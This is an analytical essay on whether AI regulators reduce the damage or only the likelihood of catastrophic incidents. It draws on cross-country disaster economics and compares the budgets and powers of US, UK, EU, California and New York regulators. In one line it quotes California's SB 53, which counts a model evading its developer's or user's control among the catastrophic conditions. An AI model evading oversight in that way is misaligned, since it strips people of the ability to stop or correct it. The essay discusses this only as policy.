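# Whether a Capable AI Regulator Reduces the Damage of Catastrophic Incidents or Only Their Probability

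## The question and the ideas it rests on

An AI regulator is a public body that tests, supervises or sanctions frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Research on natural disasters gives one reason to expect a well-funded regulator to help. *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* (Tol, 2021), a review of the empirical literature, found that countries with better governments generally lose fewer people to floods, storms and earthquakes. Does the same hold for AI, and if so, does a capable regulator reduce the damage of catastrophic incidents or only their probability?

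A capable AI regulator might make catastrophic incidents less likely, and it might also make the ones that still happen less damaging. These effects are easy to confuse because both lower expected harm, but only the second reduces the damage when an incident happens. Suppose a regulator halves the chance of an incident that would kill a million people and does nothing else. The worst case is unchanged, because the incident would still kill a million people if it happened.

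Nobody has yet measured how an AI regulator affects the severity of incidents, so the argument has to rely on comparisons with disasters and hazardous industries. Its terms must mean the same thing in those fields as they do in AI.

### Hazards, capable states and catastrophes

An intergovernmental working group of the United Nations drew up a common vocabulary for disaster risk. It defines a hazard as a process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause death, injury, damage to property or social and economic disruption. A river that floods an empty plain is therefore a hazard but not a disaster. Exposure is the presence of people, buildings and other assets where the hazard can reach them. Vulnerability is whatever makes them more susceptible to harm from the hazard, such as walls that crack in a mild tremor. The group treats disaster risk as a product of hazard, exposure, vulnerability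 and capacity, meaning the strengths and resources that a society can use.

The group's list of hazards already includes technological ones, such as dam failures, factory explosions and chemical spills, and AI fits in fairly easily. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own) acting outside its permitted limits is a hazard whether or not harm follows. The hospitals and banks whose computers it could reach are exposed, and out-of-date software makes them vulnerable. Exposure to an AI agent depends on network connections and can change in an afternoon, whereas exposure to floods depends mostly on geography and changes over decades.

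State capacity is a government's ability to raise taxes and to deliver public goods and services. Tol uses this definition and credits it to *The Origins of State Capacity* (Besley and Persson, 2009), which defines the term somewhat differently. That paper divides state capacity into fiscal capacity, the share of income that a state can tax before people hide the rest in the informal economy, and legal capacity, the reach of the courts and registries that enforce contracts and property rights. A country builds up both slowly, so its government can tax and enforce only within the limits set by past investment.

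In Besley and Persson's model, the government must decide how much capacity to build before it knows how valuable public goods will be in the next period. Their main example is war. Britain introduced its first income tax in the budget of 1798, under the financial pressure of the conflict with France. By the same logic, a government that waits for an AI catastrophe to learn whether it needs skilled inspectors will not have them when it happens. This is an inference from a general model of states, since Besley and Persson were not writing about regulators of technology. Tol's examples of what state capacity provides against disasters are dikes, storm shelters, building standards and sanitation. Tol also notes that the Netherlands began its dike-building programme soon after a mid-nineteenth-century constitution gave it a strong central government.

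California's legislators have put numbers on the word "catastrophic". Senate Bill 53, which the state enacted in September 2025 and whose text appears in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI laws, concerns risks that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident with more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage to property. The model must also have done one of the following:

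- given expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes lawful activity of the federal government. Under the law, a frontier developer is anyone who has trained or begun to train a broad, adaptable model with more than 10^26 computing operations. The heavier duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

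A catastrophic incident, then, is an AI-related event with casualties or losses on about this scale. California's threshold is a floor with no ceiling above it. An incident with 60 deaths and one with six million both qualify, so a simple count of catastrophic incidents would give them equal weight. (The law's reporting duties are a separate matter, and they reach few near misses, events that could have done serious harm but did not.)

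### Rarer or smaller

The harm that a country should expect in a year is a product of three numbers:

**expected loss = number of hazards × probability of harm × average severity**

The probability of harm is the share of hazards that do damage worth recording. Average severity is the mean damage done by the harmful hazards alone. Economists call the probability of harm the extensive margin and the severity the intensive margin. Tol estimated the two separately for natural disasters, where most earlier studies had looked only at the harm done. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) use the same two quantities in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, defining risk as the combination of the likelihood and severity of harm.

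(There is a trap in the vocabulary here. The United Nations group uses "extensive disaster risk" for frequent, mild disasters and "intensive disaster risk" for rarer, severe ones. Those are two kinds of disaster. The economists' margins are two factors in the loss from any kind.)

A state can spend money on either factor. In 1972 the economists Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker named the two options. Self-protection is spending that lowers the chance of a loss, such as buying a burglar alarm. Self-insurance is spending that lowers the size of the loss or makes up for it afterwards, without buying an insurance policy. A fire extinguisher is self-insurance because it limits the damage from a fire but does nothing to stop fires from starting.

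Ehrlich and Becker had individuals in mind. Ihori and McGuire (2008), in *National Adversity*, applied the distinction to governments, which usually cannot buy insurance for a whole country. They imagine an island that floods every other year if it builds no dikes. With dikes six feet high it floods every six years, and with dikes of fifteen feet every eleven. The island can also stockpile food in dry years to eat in wet ones. If it earns Y in a dry year and loses L in a flood, its expected welfare is

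W = p·U(Y) + (1 − p)·U(Y − L)

where p is the chance of a dry year and U is the value that the islanders put on what they consume. Dikes raise p. The stockpile shrinks the effective L.

Each kind of spending changes the price of the other. The undefended island must put aside x pounds of food in each dry year to have x pounds ready for the flood. It needs to put aside only x/5 behind six-foot dikes and x/10 behind fifteen-foot dikes. Dikes therefore reduce both the number of floods and the amount of food the island must save each dry year. If separate agencies run the two programmes, the stockpiling agency may buy enough cover to make a wet year as comfortable as a dry one. The dike agency then sees no difference between wet and dry years and concludes that preventing floods is worth nothing, because it overlooks the savings on the stockpile. Ihori and McGuire show that without coordination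 self-insurance can crowd out self-protection completely, and they think governments in practice favour insurance too much.

This result is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it depends on the stockpile making up for the whole loss. A stockpile can replace food but not people who have died, so the temptation should be weaker where mass casualties are at stake, and giving in to it would be much worse. Still, the result gives some reason to put preventing AI incidents and limiting their damage under a single body, or at least a single budget.

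### A hundred floods

On that island, every flood does the same damage, whatever its size. Real hazards vary in size, so the two margins interact in a way that can make a good regulator look bad.

Suppose a country has 100 floods a year, of which 90 are small and would kill 10 people each, and 10 are large and would kill 500 each. Without protection, the floods kill 900 + 5,000 = 5,900 people, an average of 59 per flood. The state then builds modest dikes that stop 80 of the small floods. The number of harmful floods falls by 80 per cent, from 100 to 20, but deaths fall by only 14 per cent, to 5,100, because the large floods still come over the dikes. The average number of deaths per harmful flood rises from 59 to 255.

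The average went up because the dikes removed the mild floods from the record and left the deadly ones, though no individual flood got worse. In the formula, the probability of harm dropped from 1 to 0.2 while average severity more than quadrupled, and 100 × 0.2 × 255 gives the 5,100. Tol interprets his own cross-country results in much the same way.

If the state also halves the deaths in the large floods, say by evacuating half the people in time, the total falls to 2,600. Average severity is then 130, still more than double what it was when the state did nothing. The comparison also includes two other policies.

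| Policy | Harmful floods | Deaths | Average deaths per harmful flood | Floods killing more than 50 | Floods killing more than 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 100 | 5,900 | 59 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop 80 small floods | 20 | 5,100 | 255 | 10 | 10 |
| Stop 80 small floods, halve deaths in large ones | 20 | 2,600 | 130 | 10 | 0 |
| Only halve deaths in large floods | 100 | 3,400 | 34 | 10 | 0 |
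| Stop 80 small floods and 5 large ones | 15 | 2,600 | 173 | 5 | 5 |

Average severity among recorded incidents is a poor measure of a regulator's performance. By that measure, the country that did nothing ranks above three of the four that acted, and 800 more people die under the top-ranked policy than under the best ones. The number of harmful floods is little better, since it is the same for a state that saved 800 lives and one that saved 3,300. Total deaths don't show how many people die in each flood. Halving the toll of every large flood and preventing half of the large floods both leave 2,600 dead, but under the second policy the country still faces floods that kill 500 at a time. That matters if, for example, hospitals can cope with 250 casualties at once but not 500.

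A better measure is how often losses exceed a given size:

**yearly rate of losses above x = number of hazards × probability of harm × share of harmful events with losses above x**

Preventing small floods does not change this rate at high values of x, as the last two columns of the table show, so a state that has done nothing about large floods gets no credit there. The total number of deaths can still be recovered from the rates. In the unprotected country, all 100 floods kill at least 10 people and ten of them kill another 490 each, which again gives 100 × 10 + 10 × 490 = 5,900 deaths. However, the rate must be measured at more than one threshold. Halving the deaths in each large flood from 500 to 250 does not change the rate at 50 deaths, the figure in California's definition, because 250 is also more than 50, so the improvement appears only at a higher threshold.

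Regulators of older industries already set limits in roughly this form. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable. Koessler and colleagues suggest that a limit for AI might cap the rise in the likelihood that criminals use a system to do a stated amount of economic damage. They regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such limits.

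AI risk is hard to estimate. Koessler and colleagues consider current estimates highly unreliable and recommend that, for now, companies rely mainly on capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do before extra safeguards become necessary. Historical data will not solve the problem quickly either. If a catastrophe of a given size strikes at random once in 50 years on average, a decade has an 82 per cent chance of passing without one. If a regulator cuts the rate to once in 100 years, that chance rises to 90 per cent. Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore be little evidence that a regulator had halved the risk rather than done nothing.

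### Where a regulator can act

Without a direct score, the practical approach is to separate the ways a state reduces losses and identify which term of the formula each one changes. The earliest is prevention, such as testing a model before release or banning a dangerous use of it, so that the hazard does not arise or does no harm. Prevention can stop large incidents as well as small ones, but it does not help the people exposed to an incident it fails to stop.

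Hardening means strengthening what a hazard could hit, and it reduces both the probability of a disaster and the damage one does. A sound building avoids damage in a mild earthquake and limits it in a strong one. The United Nations group distinguishes prevention, which avoids harm completely, from mitigation, which lessens it. Its examples of prevention include dams and earthquake-proof engineering, but whether these avoid harm or only lessen it depends on the hazard.

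Detection reduces damage only by giving people time to act. The same group divides an early warning system into knowledge of the risk, monitoring, communication of the warning and preparedness to act on it, and cautions that a failure in one part can make the whole system fail. The time gained is used for containment, which means stopping an incident from growing after it has begun and affects only severity. The last measure is compensation, which counts as self-insurance in Ehrlich and Becker's scheme because money offsets a loss. Compensation does pay to rebuild houses and restart businesses, but it would not change any figure in the flood table.

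## What the disaster record shows about capable states

Economists have compared disaster losses across countries for about twenty years. Of these studies, *State capacity and vulnerability to natural disasters* comes closest to testing whether capable governments make disasters rarer or smaller, because Tol estimated both effects.

Tol measured state capacity by tax revenue as a share of GDP and by the share of that revenue that comes from income taxes, which are harder to collect than, for example, stamp duties. A government funded by dividends from a state oil company can have plenty of money and still score low on both measures.

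### Two databases and three models

Most research in this field uses EM-DAT, the disaster database of the Centre for Research on the Epidemiology of Disasters in Brussels. To be included, an event must kill at least ten people, affect at least 100, or lead to a state of emergency or a call for international help (Raschky 2008, *Institutions and the losses from natural disasters*). A flood that the dikes hold back never enters EM-DAT, so researchers with no other data can study how badly protection failed but not how often it worked.

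The GAME database of CESifo, a research network in Munich, fills that gap. It contains readings from seismographs, wind gauges, thermometers and rain gauges, so it includes earthquakes and storms that hurt nobody. Tol matched the two databases and recorded zero deaths for any event that was in GAME but had no deaths in EM-DAT.

He then estimated three kinds of model. He used a logit, which models a yes-or-no outcome, to estimate the chance that an event killed anyone. To measure severity, he used a log-linear regression on the deadly events alone, relating the logarithm of the share of the population killed to the same explanatory variables. A Tobit combined all the events in one equation, with those that killed no one entered as zeros. The GAME models all controlled for the physical strength of the event, income per head and democracy.

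The results from EM-DAT alone were mixed. Countries with more tax revenue reported fewer disasters in one version of the model, and in another their disasters affected fewer people. Neither result remained statistically significant when Tol changed the exchange rates he used to compare incomes. Tax revenue was not significantly related to the number of people killed. The pattern was much clearer in the matched data.

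### Ten more points of tax revenue

For floods, the coefficient on tax revenue was −0.161 in the logit and +0.0749 in the severity regression. Both are effects of one percentage point of GDP on a logarithm, so it takes a little arithmetic to see what they mean. Take two countries of the same size, one of which collects ten points more of its GDP in tax:

**odds that a flood kills anyone: multiply by exp(10 × −0.161) = exp(−1.61) ≈ 0.20**

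**death rate in deadly floods: multiply by exp(10 × 0.0749) = exp(0.749) ≈ 2.1**

The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not. Suppose each country has 1,000 floods, and in the low-tax country 100 of them kill people, ten each on average. The odds of a deadly flood are then 100 to 900, or 0.111. In the high-tax country they are 0.022, which means about 22 deadly floods, each killing about 21 people on average. Floods therefore kill 1,000 people in the low-tax country and about 460 in the high-tax country. Expected deaths are roughly half as high in the high-tax country, even though its average deadly flood kills about twice as many people.

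This assumes that the spread of death rates is the same in both countries. The regression predicts the average of a logarithm, which a few enormous floods barely affect. If death rates varied more in high-tax countries, their true average toll would be higher than 21.

Tol did not multiply the two effects together, and doing so for the other hazards gives less reassuring results. The table shows the effect of ten more points of tax revenue, again starting from a 10 per cent chance of deaths. It leaves out volcanic eruptions and droughts, because the data contain only six deadly eruptions and seven deadly droughts.

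| Hazard | Observations | Observations with deaths | Odds of any deaths | Death rate in deadly events | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 5,882 | 171 | × 0.28 | × 2.7 | −18% |
| Storms | 7,838 | 487 | × 0.32 | × 3.8 | +31% |
| Heatwaves | 7,835 | 111 | × 0.44 | × 2.4 | +13% |
| Floods | 8,064 | 547 | × 0.20 | × 2.1 | −54% |

In all four rows, countries with more revenue had fewer deadly events but more deaths per event. For storms and heatwaves, the increase in deaths per event was large enough to raise the total death toll. Higher revenue was associated with half as many deaths from floods but a third more from storms, so the apparent effect of a bigger state depends on which type of disaster is examined.

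The effect on expected deaths also depends on the starting chance that a flood kills anyone. If half of all floods in the low-tax country were deadly, the ten extra points would cut expected deaths by only 30 per cent. Above a starting chance of about 72 per cent, expected deaths would rise, because cutting the odds by four-fifths lowers a high chance proportionally less, while the death rate still doubles. At 90 per cent, for example, the chance of deaths falls only to 64 per cent. These figures extrapolate far beyond the data, in which fewer than 7 per cent of floods killed anyone. But they show why a low rate of deadly events is weak evidence about catastrophes. When a hazard is so large that it will almost certainly kill people in any country, a state can save lives only by reducing severity.

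The share of revenue that comes from income taxes had nearly the opposite pattern. A share ten percentage points higher was associated with 29 per cent fewer deaths per deadly flood, 19 per cent fewer per deadly storm, 35 per cent fewer per deadly heatwave and 47 per cent fewer per deadly earthquake. It was also associated with 18 to 42 per cent higher odds that a flood, storm or heatwave killed anyone, and with lower odds only for earthquakes. Tol suspects that Japan may explain the earthquake exception.

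Tol's explanation of the tax-revenue results is similar to the example of the hundred floods. He thinks a growing public sector stops the smaller events first, and states that can also collect income tax then protect people against the larger ones. The regressions control for the size of each event, which should remove this kind of composition effect. But rainfall, the measure of flood size, was a poor predictor of how many people a deadly flood killed, and its coefficient was not significant. The regression therefore could not compare floods of similar severity, and Tol's explanation remains possible but untested.

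He also concludes that the probability of harm matters more than severity, because the Tobit results resemble those of the logit. In the Tobit, countries with more tax revenue lost a smaller share of their people to earthquakes, storms and floods. The resemblance supports his conclusion less than it seems to, because between 93 and 97 per cent of the observations for those three hazards had no deaths. A single equation for both whether anyone died and how many did therefore mostly reflects whether anyone died. A Tobit also gives each variable a single coefficient, so it cannot describe a country whose disasters are rarer but worse. For storms, the Tobit implies that higher tax revenue goes with fewer deaths, while multiplying the results of the two separate regressions implies more deaths.

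### Comparing a country with itself

Countries that tax heavily differ from countries that tax lightly in terrain, housing, history and much else. Economists control for all differences that stay constant over time by adding country fixed effects, which compare each country with itself in other years.

When Tol added country fixed effects, the tax-revenue results disappeared. For floods, the coefficient on the chance of deaths shrank from −0.161 to −0.011, and the one on severity went from +0.075 to −0.059. Neither new coefficient differed significantly from zero. For income tax, the effect on the severity of floods and storms changed sign and was still significant at the 5 per cent level. An income-tax share ten points higher was associated with 29 per cent fewer deaths per deadly flood across countries, but 29 per cent more within countries.

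Tol argues that tax systems change too slowly for this method to detect anything. That is a fair explanation for storms and earthquakes, where the estimates are too imprecise to rule out the original effects. It is not adequate for floods, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the within-country effect on the chance of deaths runs from about −0.08 to +0.06, which excludes the original −0.161. If taxation or anything that moves with it year by year produced the cross-country result, this test should have detected some of the effect.

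Protection may take longer to build than the period the data cover. *Gimme Shelter* (Ahlbom and Povitkina, 2016) also found no within-country effect of government quality, and it notes that roads and shelters can stay in place for years after the government that built them has changed. On that view, the differences between countries reflect decades of building, and a change in revenue would do little to reduce flood damage in the same year. A sudden increase in an AI regulator's budget might not reduce damage quickly either.

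One EM-DAT result did hold when fixed effects were included. In a sample of 655 observations, ten more points of tax revenue were associated with about two-thirds fewer people affected per disaster. But this is the estimate that was no longer statistically significant under the other exchange rates, so it is weak grounds for optimism.

### Other measures of good government

Taxation is an indirect measure of what a state can do. Other researchers have used scores for corruption, the rule of law or the quality of the civil service, and by those measures capable states appear to do better at limiting the severity of disasters.

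Kahn (2005), in *The Death Toll from Natural Disasters*, studied annual deaths in 73 nations from 1980 to 2002. Democracies and nations with better institutions had fewer deaths. Richer nations also had fewer deaths than poorer ones, despite having as many disasters. This income result seems to conflict with Tol's conclusion that the probability of harm matters most.

Kahn's and Tol's findings clash partly because they draw the line between harmful and harmless events differently. Suppose a cyclone drives 100,000 people from their homes and kills none. EM-DAT, which Kahn also used, lists that as a disaster, but Tol's regressions on deaths count it as an event with no deaths. A government that evacuates people in time therefore lowers the deaths per disaster in Kahn's data and the probability of deaths in Tol's. Some of the fall in Tol's probability of harm may come from states that could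 not stop the hazard but limited the damage so well that nobody died, rather than from prevention.

Raschky studied only the severity of disasters, using 2,792 EM-DAT disasters between 1984 and 2004. His main measure was government stability, a 12-point score that experts give for a government's ability to carry out its programme and stay in office. Each additional point was associated with 4.9 per cent fewer deaths and, in the 1,103 disasters with damage figures, about 7 per cent less economic damage relative to GDP. Adding the score raised the share of variation in deaths that the model explained from 52.9 to 53.1 per cent, so it helps very little in predicting how many people a particular disaster will kill. Raschky also held constant the number of people each disaster affected. His estimate therefore leaves out deaths that a government prevents by keeping people out of a flood's path,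 and may be too low.

In Ahlbom and Povitkina's study, published in a journal in 2017 under the names Persson and Povitkina, the estimated effect of government quality depends heavily on the other variables in the model. They measured the average number of people affected per disaster in 125 countries and scored government quality from 0 to 10 on corruption, law and order, and bureaucracy. With no other variables in the model, each extra point was associated with 40 per cent fewer people affected. (The paper gives 67.5 per cent because its formula drops a minus sign.) When they added democracy, income, population and disaster frequency, the effect shrank to less than 1 per cent.

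The link between government quality and the number of people affected reappeared when Ahlbom and Povitkina let it vary with democracy. An extra point of government quality went with about 31 per cent fewer people affected in the most egalitarian democracies, which score about 9 out of 10 on their scale, but about 44 per cent more in countries that score 2. They reason that elections and a free press create demand for protection, which a competent administration supplies. A capable government that answers to a small elite can build its shelters where the elite lives. If this carries over to AI, a skilled regulator will reduce harm only for the people whose complaints can reach it. However, the pattern appeared in comparisons between countries and not within them.

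Cyclones allow a cleaner test because meteorologists record each storm's path and wind speed. Deaths depend heavily on both, so if a study ignores them, a country that was hit less severely can appear more capable than it is. In her dissertation, *Institutions, Poverty, and Tropical Cyclone Mortality*, Tennant (2019) combined storm tracks with population maps for more than a thousand cyclones between 1979 and 2016. Among populations with similar exposure to wind and rain, fewer people died where national government was more effective. Deaths were higher when a storm hit the poorer part of a country.

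Tennant and Gilmore (2020) built on this work in *Government effectiveness and institutions as determinants of tropical cyclone mortality*, using annual scores for 67 countries. *Hurricanes and Health Equity*, a review of research on who suffers most from hurricanes, reports that their models also included income per head, school enrolment, infant mortality and whether politically excluded ethnic groups lived in the storm's path. Only five of the studies in that review, or 4 per cent, examined structural causes such as governance.

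Two cyclones in the Bay of Bengal illustrate the difference a government can make. PRIO's *Peace and good institutions save lives from floods* reports that Bangladesh evacuated millions of people before Cyclone Amphan in 2020, and that the death toll was a fraction of those from comparable floods in earlier decades. When Cyclone Nargis struck Myanmar in 2008, the government obstructed international aid and overlooked ethnic minorities in the flooded areas. The Bangladeshi authorities could not have stopped Amphan, so any good they did came from reducing the harm it caused.

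Research mostly links lower corruption to fewer disaster deaths. *Institution, economic development, and impact of natural disasters*, which covers 1984 to 2008, found fewer deaths in countries with less public-sector corruption. Better legal systems were associated with fewer deaths only in the OECD, a group of mainly rich democracies. Tol found no significant effect of corruption in the EM-DAT disaster database.

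The evidence on government spending is harder to use. In Tol's review, Lin (2015) is among the studies that found less vulnerability where governments spend more, while Fankhauser and McDermott (2014) found no significant effect. Tol also lists a 2007 paper by Toya and Skidmore among the studies that found less vulnerability, but Raschky reports that the same paper linked smaller governments to fewer deaths. It would be unwise to draw conclusions from the size of a government's budget alone.

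Harrer, in *State Capacity, Disaster Mortality and Disaster Losses*, ran a linear regression on 191 countries and found that more effective governments were associated with fewer deaths but higher economic losses. Raschky found lower losses, but measured them relative to GDP. The results likely differ because capable states tend to be rich and have more valuable property to damage. California's definition of a catastrophic AI risk counts both casualties and property damage, so a capable country could reach the billion-dollar damage threshold more often than a poor one while protecting its people better.

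### Income, reverse causation and missing deaths

Rich countries tend to be well governed, which makes it hard to tell what protects their people. In Ahlbom and Povitkina's data, the correlation between government quality and the logarithm of income per head is 0.71, and when they added income to the analysis, it accounted for most of what government quality had seemed to explain. Tol and Raschky also controlled for income and still found effects of taxation and stability, so wealth cannot explain everything. Controlling for income may also understate the effect of government. Courts that enforce contracts help a country grow rich, so part of what looks like the effect of wealth may be a delayed effect of good government.

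Income does not protect people everywhere, either. *Nature, Socioeconomics and Adaptation to Natural Disasters* analysed 2,194 large floods in 108 countries between 1985 and 2008. In developing countries, higher income was associated with fewer floods and with fewer deaths in floods of a given magnitude, but in developed countries it was associated with more deaths.

Causation may also run from disasters to governments. Tol's review cites evidence that disasters slow economic growth, especially in poor countries, and a study by Escaleras and Register that found more corruption after disasters. If floods make governments poorer and more corrupt, a comparison across countries exaggerates how much bad government adds to the toll of floods. The bias could also go the other way. Benali and colleagues (2019) argue that disasters drive public spending. If so, some governments are large because their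 countries are disaster-prone, and they will look less effective than they are.

Capable states are also better at finding and recording their dead, which can make them look more vulnerable. Tol suspects this is why heatwaves appear to kill more people in richer countries. For economic damage, Raschky warns that developing countries have a reason to exaggerate their losses when asking for aid, and often lack the insurers and statistical offices that would measure them accurately.

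Even good statistics can miss most of the deaths a disaster causes. *Mortality caused by tropical cyclones in the United States* followed death rates for 15 years after each storm that hit the mainland between 1930 and 2015. It estimated that the average storm led to between 7,000 and 11,000 extra deaths, while government statistics recorded an average of 24 immediate deaths. If that estimate is even roughly right, the cross-country studies compare only a small and unrepresentative share of the deaths.

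An experiment would settle many of these questions, and Tennant tried to use one from the Philippines, where a development programme had chosen which places to help by lottery. She compared cyclone deaths in those places with deaths in the places that missed out. Randomisation removed confounding, but a few places with extreme storms and extreme vulnerability dominated the results, and the estimates were too imprecise to use. A trial of AI oversight would have the same problem if it counted catastrophes, because a handful of cases would determine the result. Tol recommends methods that don't need a lottery, such as comparing places on either side of a border or tracking outcomes after a government reform.

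### What the record supports on each margin

The evidence that capable states lower the probability of harm comes from large and fairly regular differences between countries. Higher tax revenue was associated with lower odds of deaths from earthquakes, storms, heatwaves and floods, and governments have obvious ways to reduce those odds, such as dikes and building codes. But the association disappeared when Tol compared each country with itself over time, and for floods, imprecise estimates cannot explain the disappearance. It is reasonable to believe that state capacity makes deadly disasters rarer, but not to treat the fivefold fall in the odds as a forecast of what a stronger regulator would achieve.

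The link between state capacity and disaster severity depends on how researchers measure capacity. Deadly events killed more people in countries with more tax revenue. Disasters killed fewer people under stable governments, and cyclones killed fewer under effective ones. These findings could all be true if revenue mainly buys protection against small events and competence determines how a country copes with larger ones. The cyclone evidence deserves the most weight because it accounts for who was in the storm's path. If this reading is correct, an AI regulator's budget will be a poorer guide to how well it limits damage than the skill of its staff and its power to get things done.

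There is much less evidence about the very largest events. Tol, Raschky, and Ahlbom and Povitkina all estimated average effects, which depend mostly on the many moderate disasters in their data. The study of American cyclones did look at extremes, and found that long-run deaths in the 1.4 per cent of cases with the strongest winds were lower than the trend among weaker storms would predict. It suggests that the worst storms may attract more attention and therefore more effective relief, but the difference in deaths was not statistically significant.

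## The money, staff and powers of today's AI regulators

The disaster studies compared governments that had built up their dikes and civil services over generations, while the oldest AI regulators date from 2023. Britain's regulator has money and experts but cannot compel companies to do anything. The European Union's regulator has strong legal powers but has been able to enforce them only since August 2026. The American federal body has a small budget and cannot compel companies either.

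### Five regulators

The American body is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), until recently called CAISI. It is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). CAISSI gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, counts about $15 million for the 2026 financial year because it includes part of a federal loan. IFP also estimates that one technical employee costs about $350,000 a year in total. At that rate, $10 million would pay for 28 technical employees and leave almost nothing for computers.

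The centre had no permanent head in November 2026. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*. The head of NIST has been filling in.

Under its official mandate, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre makes voluntary agreements with developers, helps with voluntary standards, and evaluates dangerous capabilities. Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to testing before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS. Any of these companies could withdraw without breaking the law.

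The British AI Security Institute is a research organisation inside a government ministry. By its own figures, it receives £66 million a year, employs more than 100 technical staff and has priority access to over £1.5 billion worth of public computing facilities. The Treasury promised it another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread over four years, that would raise its annual budget by almost half.

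The AI minister, Narayan (2026), said in *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, that the institute's role is to build up evidence and suggest mitigations. By April 2026 the institute had tested over 30 models, but it cannot insist on testing any of them. When a member of the House of Lords raised this in a July debate (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the minister replied that the best regulation is specific to each sector that uses AI.

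The EU's AI Office has the legal authority that the British institute lacks. Under the AI Act, the European Commission, of which the office is a part, can demand documents from developers of general-purpose models and test the models itself. It can also order a developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. CSIS found that the EU regime covers more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The office is not an independent agency, so its staff answer to commissioners who also want AI companies to invest in Europe.

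California divided the work between two existing offices. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services, which answers to the governor, receives reports of critical incidents. Only the attorney general, who is elected separately, can sue a developer for breaking the law, for up to $1 million per violation. California is unusual in giving part of the job to an agency that mainly works to limit the damage from wildfires and earthquakes, although its main AI task so far is collecting reports.

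*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing SB 53, describes a bargain in which companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and the state checks it. The guide adds that California will need to strengthen its evaluation capacity.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which the governor signed in December 2025, creates an office inside the state's financial regulator. Developers will have to report incidents within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. By comparison, the maximum European fine for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue would be $300 million.

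### Before and after an incident

Some of these powers apply before anything goes wrong, and others are useful once an incident has begun. Testing and published safety frameworks clearly belong to the first group. So do fines, because they work mainly by deterrence. An order to withdraw a model can belong to either group, depending on when officials issue it.

| Regulator | Before an incident | After one has begun |
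|---|---|---|
| CAISSI (US) | Voluntary testing and standards | No power to compel information or stop a model |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | Voluntary testing, advice on safeguards | No power to compel information or stop a model |
| AI Office (EU) | Compulsory testing, fines, market restrictions | Compelled information, orders to reduce risk, withdrawal or recall |
| California | Published safety frameworks, fines | Incident reports |
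| New York | Published safety frameworks, fines | Incident reports within 72 hours |

Only the EU has much in the right-hand column. Its powers are mainly for making developers obey the Act, and they are too new for anyone to know whether officials could use them within hours.

American legislators have deliberately left out nearly all duties that would limit the damage once an incident has begun. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. CSIS found that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes that duty. Legislators also removed compulsory outside evaluation from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act before they became law, and among the enacted state laws that CSIS compared, only Illinois's SB 315 requires it. Every framework requires companies to write and publish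 a safety plan and to assess and reduce risks, all of which they can do before an incident.

A government can sometimes use other laws to do what its AI regulator can't. In June 2026 the American government used export controls to cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, a stronger measure than anything in CAISI's mandate.

Britain is still working out what to do after an AI incident. In October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced work on how to respond to incidents involving AI agents and how companies might report near misses. It warned that a major incident of this kind could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments usually prepare for.

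The pattern extends beyond these five regulators. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, led an assessment of 24 countries on 22 indicators, using public information up to the end of August 2026. These are the shares of countries in which they found relatively stable arrangements for five of the tasks:

| Task | Share of the 24 countries |
|---|---|
| Setting and updating standards | About two-thirds |
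| Spotting and monitoring risks | About two-thirds |
| Responding to incidents and recovering from them | About 40% |
| Reporting incidents and near misses | About a quarter |
| Limiting what models may do once deployed | About a fifth |

More countries are ready to set standards than to handle an incident. But limits on deployed models, which also help prevent incidents, are the rarest of the five. The bigger divide may therefore be between writing rules and controlling what models do.

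The assessment has limits as evidence. The World Internet Conference, which issued it, says it is not a ranking, and the contributors include staff of Alibaba, Baidu and Huawei. The grades are based on public documents, and the arrangements described there may work badly in practice. A country with good general emergency services might also cope better than its grade for AI incidents suggests.

### Why tax revenue is a poor guide

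Tol measured state capacity by taxation, which makes sense for floods because dikes and drains are expensive, but an AI regulator is cheap. IFP estimates that a fully equipped American centre would cost $84 million a year, about the price of one F-35 fighter. The British institute's £66 million is about 0.005 per cent of Britain's roughly £1.3 trillion in annual public spending. The United States could easily afford either sum, so its difficulty in raising taxes cannot explain why its centre gets $10 million.

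IFP calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to the task as Britain does. That looks too high, since 0.005 per cent of federal spending of about $7 trillion is around $350 million. Even that is 35 times the centre's funding.

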